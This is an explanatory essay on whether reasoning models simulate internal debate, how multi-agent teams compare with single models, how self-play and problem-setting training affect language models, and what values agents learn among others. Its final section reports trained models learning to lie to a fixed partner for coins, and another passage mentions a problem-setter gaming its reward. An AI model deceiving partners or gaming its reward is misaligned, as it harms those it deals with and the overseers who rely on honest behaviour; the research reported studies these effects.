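Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has taught many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning, called a trace, often reads like several people arguing. If the arguing is what improves the answers, even a model that works alone could need an exchange of views while it thinks.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that reasoning models simulate a conversation. They argue that these models owe part of their accuracy to a "society of thought", a simulated exchange between different perspectives inside one model, and not just to the length of their reasoning traces.

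### Counting questions, disagreements and voices

The researchers collected reasoning traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They gave the same problems to instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. The closest comparisons are between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 and between QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, since each pair shares a base model.

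Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each trace and counted four conversational behaviours: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another approach, disagreeing, and reconciling two views. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, the researchers found that the share of traces with repeated questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. The gap was 21 points for shifts and 19 for reconciliation. The gaps between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were larger, at 46 points for questions, 38 for shifts, 34 for reconciliation and 29 for disagreement.

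On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected its own reading of a molecule ("But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene"). DeepSeek-V3 never corrected itself on that problem and gave a wrong estimate.

Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, at 0.63 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding how many perspectives a trace contains is harder. The researchers had Gemini estimate the number, fill in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, and assign every word to one of them. Gemini found five perspectives in the chemistry trace, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions.

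To test this method, the researchers removed the speakers' names from transcripts of 1,196 public debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't show whether Gemini would find several people in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) warns that assuming models are like humans influences researchers' methods, and using a personality questionnaire for parts of a text looks like an example of this.

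The evidence so far is only correlational. DeepSeek-R1's traces were more conversational on harder problems, and in a statistical model, social behaviour accounted for a little over 20 per cent of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. But reinforcement learning changed many things about these models at once, and conversational phrases may just accompany whichever change improved the answers.

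### Strengthening the conversation

Kim and colleagues therefore also intervened on a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in a particular kind of text. They chose a feature that is active on words like "Oh!", when a speaker is surprised or realises something, and strengthened or weakened it while the model solved Countdown puzzles. These puzzles involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

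Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and made all four conversational behaviours more frequent. It is less clear that conversation itself affects accuracy. The researchers also strengthened 300 randomly chosen features that were more conversational than average and 300 that were less so, and accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher with the more conversational ones. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from something more specific to surprise, which is a natural reaction to noticing a mistake.

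Pushing the feature in the opposite direction tests necessity more directly. The traces became declarative, with less questioning and disagreement, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent. The model could solve nearly as many puzzles with much less simulated conversation, though some conversation may have remained.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on 500 worked solutions before giving it reinforcement learning on Countdown. One version was trained on dialogues between two to four characters, and another on monologues that solved the same puzzles. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version was right about 38 per cent of the time and the monologue version about 28 per cent. With a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. It is unclear whether the advantage lasts, because the paper's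 main text says the dialogue versions end up more accurate, while a figure caption says the two kinds converge.

A version of Qwen with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version, reaching about 58 per cent after 250 steps. Its reward depended only on correct answers and formatting, but questions and disagreements became more common in its traces as it improved. Checking and backtracking became more common too, so this result can't show which of these behaviours helped.

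### Conversation or checking

Perhaps good reasoning requires checking one's work, and people happen to write their checking as dialogue. They write "wait" and "but" when they notice a mistake, even when they are alone, and a model that learned from their writing would use the same words. Checking doesn't require dialogue, however. A simple sudoku program tries a digit and goes back if it finds a contradiction.

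Some of the study's results fit this explanation. Strengthening the surprise feature added almost six explicit checks per trace. The training texts also differed in more than the number of speakers. In the paper's sample dialogue, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32 and start recalculating. The sample monologue goes straight to the right answer and confirms it. If the other texts were similar, the dialogues gave the model more examples of recovering from mistakes. A fairer comparison would include monologues in which one voice makes and corrects the same mistakes.

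Another result fits it less well. The researchers estimated that checking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target accounted for only about a fifth of the surprise feature's effect on accuracy. But they counted a check only when the trace explicitly compared a result with the target, so other kinds of checking could account for some of the rest.

Even if the dialogue itself helps, it is only a limited form of interaction. One network writes all the voices, and each has access to everything the others have written. AlphaZero also played both sides of its games, but each side won by exploiting the other's weaknesses. In these experiments, the whole trace receives a single reward, with no separate reward for a simulated critic that wins the argument.

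Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a reasoning trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion. They point to theories in which human thought is itself an internalised conversation, an idea close to Vygotsky's. But if every self-correction counts as an exchange of views, the claim that intelligence needs such exchanges during thinking is almost true by definition, and it would give a developer no reason to run more than one agent.

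### The "next intelligence explosion"

Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the study, build on it to make a much larger claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026), an essay with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton. An "intelligence explosion" usually means a single AI improving itself until it far surpasses people. The three expect a social one instead, because they think every earlier leap in intelligence created a new kind of group rather than a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. They conclude that more powerful AI will come from "composing richer social systems", in which people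 and many AI agents work together, rather than from one enormous model.

The essay overstates the experimental evidence when it says that conversational structure "causally accounts" for reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. The study's estimate for that advantage, a little over 20 per cent, was correlational. The interventions used much smaller models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles.

The paper's history starts from the disputed premise that primate intelligence followed group size and "not habitat difficulty". It cites only Dunbar's 1998 paper for this, but larger comparisons have since linked primate brain size to diet or home range more consistently than to group size.

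The later steps are better supported, since language and writing clearly did let knowledge accumulate, but a language model can learn that knowledge from text. The scribe example shows that an institution can achieve things its members don't understand. This doesn't imply that a group will outperform one very capable member with the same resources, and researchers can use AI to test directly whether it does.

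### The price of a discussion

If five copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds, they produce 15 answers, so they should do better than one copy answering once, even if the discussion doesn't help. A fair comparison gives the single model the same resources, for example by letting it answer many times independently and taking the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers cost as much as a debate. Cost here means tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads or writes. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, the number is

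*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

The first term counts the answers the agents write. The second accounts for the tokens they use to read each other's answers in every round after the first. *r* is the fraction of an independent attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If *r* is 0.2, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 23 independent attempts.

Whether debate appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In one set of experiments that the paper re-examines, a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 67.0 per cent for a single answer and 74.7 per cent for a simple vote among five independent answers, which used less computation than the debate. Across nine studies, teams failed to beat an alternative that used sampling or matched resources in 74 per cent of comparisons. But six of the nine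 studies are sceptical audits, so they are not a representative sample of the research.

The main result in favour of teams comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. A single attempt scored 64.3 per cent. With comparable amounts of computation, voting scored 68.7 per cent, debate 70.0 and a mixture of agents 71.4. In a mixture of agents, several copies of the model answer, further copies read and improve those answers, and a final copy combines them.

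Gaps this small could partly be due to chance. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the same benchmark, the mixture scored about 7 points below voting with the same compute, and debate was about level with it. A larger model may be better at combining other models' answers, but the two experiments differ in other ways too.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

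Multiple-choice questions give a team little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on longer tasks, in which agents use tools and respond to what they find. The experiments used nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent counts as +81 per cent.

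| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The researchers matched the total number of reasoning steps, but they estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. This favored the teams, so their losses are stronger evidence than their gains.

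Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. A single agent working through the sources in turn covered too few of them. Even the team whose members only passed their results to an aggregator, without exchanging messages, scored 57 per cent higher than a single agent, so most of the benefit seems to come from working in parallel rather than from discussion. Single agents still completed about a third of these tasks, so the team was useful but not always necessary.

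Each step of a Minecraft plan depends on the one before it. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the blocks into place. A team of three had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and coordination used up effort that could have gone into reasoning.

Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds, the stronger models of late 2026 should gain less from teams on tasks like these, though perhaps not on harder ones. The effect also varies between models of similar strength. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested models on writing programs along with proofs that the programs work. It reports that dividing the job into subgoals helped Gemini 3, but did worse than a sequence of attempts by one agent for GPT-5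 and Claude 4.5.

### What gets lost between agents

There is a mathematical reason to expect losses. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single model can see, and *M* a message written on the basis of *C*. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard result from information theory:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

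where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that sees only the summary is at best no worse off. This assumes that the single model makes full use of what it can see. It also concerns information and not effort, so a discussion could still help by prompting more thought.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require linking several facts, giving single models and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, single models averaged 41.8 per cent and the teams between 33.3 and 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the best teams scored almost the same as the single models. Teams did better than single models with only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. One kind of team also did better when the researchers replaced 70 per cent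 of the words in the context with random ones, probably because working in separate steps helped it filter out the noise.

Discussion should be most useful when each agent knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choosing among four candidates. All five agents saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Voting without discussion, using a similar number of tokens, was correct about 1 per cent of the time. But agents that received messages from debates about other questions scored 24.8 per cent, so the content of the discussion doesn't seem to have helped.

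The agents mostly failed to share their private facts. Every agent mentioned all its facts in only 6 per cent of cases, and an agent almost never abandoned the wrong candidate when its four partners had all named that candidate too. A single copy of the same model, given all the facts, chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time.

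## Training language models with and against each other

A team of agents can help a language model while it works on a task, but the help ends when the team disbands. Competing with other models during training could have a more lasting effect, because the model might then reason better even when it works alone. The hide-and-seek agents learned little that they could use elsewhere, but they started with no knowledge. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and competition might teach it to use that knowledge better.

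### One model on both sides of the table

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three simple games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a negotiation in which two players trade resources that they value differently. In all three, one player's gain is the other's loss. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The game program gives a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

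As in AlphaZero, a single network plays both sides, here with a different instruction for each role. This arrangement makes training unstable. Some roles are easier to win from than others, and a player who moves first and wins may have played no better than usual. The researchers therefore keep a running average *b* of the results for each game and role. After a game with result *R*, they compute

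*b* ← 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*

*A* = *R* − *b*

and use *A* in place of the raw result to adjust the network. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts for about 0.6 if the model moved first and 1.4 if it moved second, and a draw counts against the first player and in favour of the second. When the researchers left this correction out, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

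With the correction, the models improved on eight tests that had nothing to do with the games, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. The table gives average scores. The imitation column shows what happened when the same models instead learned to copy 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of adjustable internal numbers, and "Base" marks a model that has not yet had training to follow instructions.)

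| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10 points, while the other two, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 1 to 2. Self-play may therefore mostly add something that the usual later stages of training add anyway.

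### How much of the gain is reasoning

Some of the gain may come from how the researchers tested the models. *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also tested Qwen3-4B-Base before any further training. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the model scored 77.5 per cent in *SAGE*'s tests but 42.4 per cent in SPIRAL's, and SPIRAL's training raised it only to 61.6. On a set of olympiad problems, it scored 49.0 per cent in *SAGE* without further training and 41.8 per cent in SPIRAL after training. The two teams sampled answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A base model often rambles or puts its answer where the marking program doesn't find it, and almost any training can fix this. On at least two of the eight tests, Liu and colleagues put worked examples in the base model's prompts, which should have reduced this problem.

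This objection applies less to the lead over imitation, which was between 1 and 7 points, because copying thousands of well-formed answers also teaches a model to finish and format its own. But this comparison is between reinforcement learning and imitation, and reinforcement learning could have the advantage with or without an opponent.

Another reason to be careful with small gains is that reinforcement learning sometimes seems to bring out reasoning that a model had already picked up from text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which training with spurious rewards raised some models' mathematics scores, and another in which training on one problem worked about as well as training on 7,500.

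Liu and colleagues also trained the model against an opponent that moved at random. Those games supplied plenty of noisy rewards, but training collapsed. Against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model improved for a while and then levelled off, and it gained less on the reasoning tests than it did with self-play. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent. The researchers think it learned to exploit Gemini's fixed patterns of play, but a model that was getting better at the games in general would also win more often. Either way, self-play and training against Gemini both used reinforcement learning on the same games, so an opponent that improves along with the learner does seem to help.

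The learner may not have to play anyone itself. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on board games through self-play, then turned the programs' records into written explanations of which move was best, what the alternatives were and how the opponent might reply. Qwen3-4B-Base learned from these explanations without playing any games in training, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

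### Games for one player

SPIRAL's main comparisons don't include the most important alternative, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with the same amount of computation. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *GlyphBench*, but with single-player games and puzzles shown to the model as grids of text symbols. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, using the same training recipe each time, then tested each version on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds.

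The untrained model solved 56.0 per cent of the test problems. Training on code raised this to 59.0, on mathematics to 62.3 and on games to 63.5. Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.2 points (interval 0.4 to 2.0), so the difference is probably real but small. Some of the test problems were games, which may have favoured the version trained on games. On separate tests of competition mathematics and software repair, the changes were inconclusive.

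This study used a newer model and different tests from SPIRAL, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. But it shows that playing games without an opponent can improve a model's reasoning about as much as practising mathematics does. SPIRAL's gains may likewise come from practice in thinking several steps ahead, with the opponent serving as one convenient source of problems.

### Twenty-six new games

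Training on more games than SPIRAL's three might produce larger gains. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to invent new ones. One model writes the rules of a game, and a second turns them into code inside a fixed template that handles rewards and hidden information. A third model, from a different family, programs the same rules without access to the first version. If the two programs ever produce different winners, the system discards the game. This process produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three made 336 variants with different rules, board sizes and notation.

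Training has two stages. The model first copies the reasoning and moves of the larger Qwen3-32B as it plays these games against itself, and then plays against itself with reinforcement learning. With so many variants, each one comes up too rarely for a running average to be reliable. The researchers therefore estimate the expected result as

*b* = (*nȳ* + *κm*)/(*n* + *κ*)

where *ȳ* is the average result of the *n* other recent plays of the same game from the same seat, *m* is a prediction from the game's rules and size based on results across the whole collection, and *κ* sets how much the prediction counts. In the main experiments each game was played at least five times per step and *κ* was 4, so with exactly five plays the two estimates counted equally.

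The scores below are averages over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects. In the second column, the model copied the same amount of text from the same teacher, but the text was solutions to ordinary reasoning problems instead of games.

| Model | Before | Copying, ordinary problems | Copying, games | Copying games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
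| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a larger model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, copying accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points across the four models, and with SPIRAL's original credit assignment it made two of them slightly worse. As material to copy, games were only modestly better than ordinary problems, and for Mistral-Nemo they were clearly worse. Games are still practical because nobody has to write or mark the problems.

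Li and colleagues tried to rule out that the model was only learning to format its answers. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same games with the reasoning removed, and its score fell to 28.8. The drop shows that the written reasoning matters, but it is a poor test of whether the model only learned formatting, because this version had also learned to answer without thinking first.

Their results on scale come from the copying stage. With the number of recorded games held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. Recording more games from all 29 families helped up to about 1,000 games, but hardly at all after that. Variety mattered more than quantity, and varied tasks had also seemed to matter for the agents in XLand.

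### Setting problems for a copy of oneself

Other systems drop the contest and have one copy of a model write problems for another to solve. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model invents small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will print or finding an input that produces a given result. The system runs the code to find the right answer, and rewards the model both for solving puzzles and for inventing useful ones. *R-Zero* (2025) divides the work similarly, but it starts without any example problems and judges answers by whether the solver's own attempts agree.

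SAGE adds two more roles. A challenger writes problems, a planner outlines a solution, a solver carries it out and a critic filters out bad problems and plans. The same network plays all four roles, with different instructions for each. Training begins with about 500 problems written by people, and a program checks the answers. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver fails, so without the critic it would be rewarded for writing nonsense.

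The largest gains Peng and colleagues report for a model with 7 billion parameters are 8.9 points on one coding test and 10.7 on the olympiad problems, but its average over nine tests rose only from 47.6 to 50.1. A smaller model's average rose from 40.4 to 42.0, and Qwen3-4B-Base's from 55.7 to 55.9, with a slight fall in mathematics. When the same team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Absolute Zero's method, the average dropped to 49.5. Absolute Zero's inventors might have gotten better results with their own method, so the drop doesn't establish that the method is worse, but it does show that the benefit is easy to lose. The main comparison also lacks a model trained only on the 500 starting problems with ordinary reinforcement learning.

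*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares problem-setting with carefully tuned ordinary reinforcement learning. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, tried to prove 3,323 theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a second copy, the setter, wrote an easier related one. The setter received no reward if the solver never proved the new theorem or found it among the easiest. Otherwise, the reward increased with the theorem's difficulty. A third copy, the guide, scored how relevant and how cleanly stated the new theorem was.

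For the same number of generated attempts, this method consistently proved more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning, and curves fitted to the results suggest that it would eventually prove 7 per cent more. It also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved, though it had run for twice as many attempts. This is the clearest evidence that a second role can add something that more of the usual training does not. However, the model had been practising on these same theorems throughout, so the result doesn't show broader ability.

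When the setter couldn't see which theorems remained unproved, it produced plenty of difficult problems that didn't help with those theorems, and the solver did no better than with ordinary training. Without the guide, over 80 per cent of the setter's theorems ended in long strings of alternatives joined by "or", which were hard to prove and taught the solver little.

### Partner or task generator

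The setter hardly seems like a social partner, because the solver never interacts with it and only receives a problem that could have come from a textbook. A mathematician stuck on a theorem will often try an easier version first, and nobody would call that social interaction. Bailey and colleagues also tried a setter that never learned. Training with this setter still beat ordinary training, but the solver soon learned all it could from its problems. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having suitable problems, and part from problems that change as the solver improves.

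The same seems to be true when the problems are questions for a search engine. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents trained on questions set by a copy of themselves with Search-R1, which learned by reinforcement from questions with human-supplied answers. On three versions of Qwen3, Dr. Zero, an existing self-play method, averaged 35.0, 38.0 and 39.3 per cent across seven tests, against 34.2, 38.0 and 34.7 for Search-R1. The paper's new method let a teacher see how the setter had built each question and guide the student word by word, which raised the self-play scores by another 1 or 2 points at most. Self-set questions were therefore a good substitute for human ones, which is useful when human ones run out, but the copy served as a source of practice questions rather than as a social partner.

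An opponent in a game is closer to a partner, because its replies depend on what the learner does. SPIRAL's training also helped in unfamiliar games against another player. In one, Truth and Deception, the model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6 to 84.0 per cent. But none of the eight reasoning tests required the model to understand anyone else. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on two games designed to exercise that kind of understanding. In one, a speaker picks the single clue that will best help a listener identify an object. In the other, an attacker tries to lure a defender into saying a secret word. Their training method also takes account of how each player's learning will change the other's. The models then did better than conventionally trained ones in unfamiliar strategic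 situations. These models were plainly learning about other agents, but the skill measured was social rather than general intelligence.

### Learning to direct a team

Developers may also want a model to be good at working with others. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can split a job among copies of itself working in parallel. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), it was the only industrial system in the sample whose developers had publicly said they trained the directing agent by reinforcement learning. The directing agent can choose to create sub-agents, and the training penalises it for creating ones that run without contributing to the job. Moonshot reports teams of up to 100 sub-agents taking 1,500 coordinated steps, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6.

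Those figures describe how large the teams are, not how much better they perform. According to the survey, too little detail has been published for anyone to reproduce the training. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as directors of teams, Kimi K2.5 kept more sub-agents running at once than any other model but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Keeping many agents busy is apparently easier to learn than dividing a job well. Even if a model directed a team perfectly, that would not show that the training had made it more capable when working alone.

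### How large the benefit is

For models that could already follow instructions or reason, self-play on games has raised average scores on reasoning tests by about 3 points at most. Base models have gained more, but ordinary training and copying also produce large gains in them. I expect that only part of the gains from self-play comes from having an opponent rather than from practice, but no experiment here compares a model trained against an opponent with an otherwise identical model that solves equally varied problems alone.

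The gains also tend to level off, as Liu and colleagues found in long runs. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, trained with a different method, stopped improving after the third of six rounds. Bailey and colleagues sustained their gains for much longer, but only with a guide to stop the setter from gaming its reward and a computer to check every proof.

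Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with short answers that a program can mark. The leading companies may get more from the same methods with far larger models, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell. The public experiments support the view that other agents, or copies of the model playing their part, are a useful and cheap source of practice for a model that has already learned from human text. Every one of these models could solve many of the test problems before it trained with an opponent.

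## What agents learn to value when trained among others

Training against other agents has so far made language models only modestly more capable. It may have a larger effect on how they treat others, and Ngo expects it to help shape an AI's core motivations. "Values" here means an agent's tendencies in behaviour, such as whether it cooperates, deceives or follows norms. An agent can have values in this sense whether or not it feels anything.

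### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if they all do so. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points one player earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

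In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. But two defectors earn 1 point each, while two cooperators earn 3.

Repeating the game can change the best policy. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's last move. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 instead of 3, then 0 instead of 3 when the partner retaliates, and 3 a round after that. The defection gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. If δ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one, defecting doesn't pay when

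3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3

Steady cooperation earns more than permanent defection once δ exceeds a half, but alternating between the two moves can still earn more than either. At δ = 0.6, alternation is worth about 7.8 points in total, steady cooperation 3/(1 − δ) = 7.5, and permanent defection 6.5. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 points and alternation only about 26.

If the partner never responds to what the player does, defecting earns more than cooperating at any value of δ, because it doesn't affect the partner's later moves. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting earns 5 a round instead of 3. Against one who tosses a coin, it earns an average of 3 instead of 1.5.

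Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, so the same learner with the same reward function can become cooperative or selfish depending on who it trained with. The weight it gives to future rewards also matters, and experimenters can set this weight by ending the game at random. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments between language models and classic strategies in which the chance of ending after each round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. These chances correspond to weights of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation would be the best reply to tit-for-tat only at the first two weights.

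Even a high weight doesn't guarantee that two learners will cooperate. If both have learned to defect, each finds that cooperating alone earns nothing, and neither discovers that the other might have cooperated in return.

### Apples and wolves

Cooperation outside such games is rarely a single choice, because an agent also has to learn how to cooperate. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied this with two simple video games.

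In the game Gathering, two agents earn a point for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, but much less where apples were plentiful.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and each wolf near the capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was higher.

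Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. In these games, more capable learners were better at whichever behaviour took more skill. We therefore shouldn't assume that greater capability will generally make agents either more or less cooperative.

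Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games, the reverse of what happens against tit-for-tat. In Gathering, this is probably because firing takes time now and brings a benefit later, when the rival is out of the way. Patience also favours cooperation only if cooperating now brings a better response later, and each agent treated the other as part of its environment, without considering how its own conduct would change what the other learned.

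### What ordinary training does to language models

DeepMind's agents began with no knowledge of human norms. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about fairness and trust, which might protect it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from several families against copies of themselves, rewarding each side only for its own points. They called the moves in the prisoner's dilemma A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

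Before training, the models cooperated more than purely greedy players would, but training removed this extra cooperation. Training also led to greedy play in two games about dividing goods. In one, each player privately gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other, so neither knows what the coins are worth to it until they compare hands. The players exchange messages, and then each says how many coins it wants. Both would do best over time by telling the truth and leaving the coins to whoever values them more. The trained models told the truth but then asked for all the coins.

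The agents learned to deceive when their partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was not being trained. When the learner held scissors and its partner held rock, the learner would sometimes insist that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more. GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, accepted this. Nobody had rewarded lying itself, but lying earned coins, and it kept earning them because the partner never learned from being cheated.

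A partner that does learn calls for more foresight. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a course on the subject, compares the situation to training a puppy, where one has to think about what the puppy will learn from each encounter as well as what happens now. Piche and colleagues built something similar into the training. Let *A*ₜ be how much better than expected round *t* turned out for the agent, and *B*ₜ the same for its partner. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to *A*ₜ. Their method uses

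*A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ(γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

where γ is the weight on the future and β sets the strength of the added term. If recent rounds went well for the agent, the sum in brackets is positive, and training favours moves that help the partner. If they went badly, the sum is negative, and training favours moves that hurt the partner. The formula amounts to a graded version of tit-for-tat.

With this term, models averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 (the score for mutual defection) without it. A new learner trained against one of the finished models learned that cooperating was its best policy. The method is fragile, since two of eight runs produced greedy models and training broke down in all three attempts with a model from another family.

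### Working out who the partner is

During training, Piche and colleagues' method requires information about how well the partner is doing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by changing only the mix of partners.

The agents were small networks that played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Half the games were against another learner, and half were against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the moves.

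The learners came to cooperate with each other. They defected against each other in two controls, one where the researchers told each agent who its partner was and another where they removed the fixed strategies. The learners in the second control still had each other as partners, so having other agents to train with was not enough for cooperation. They also needed a variety of partners and uncertainty about which one they faced.

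Further experiments took the process apart:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to recognise its partner's habits during a game and switch to the best reply.
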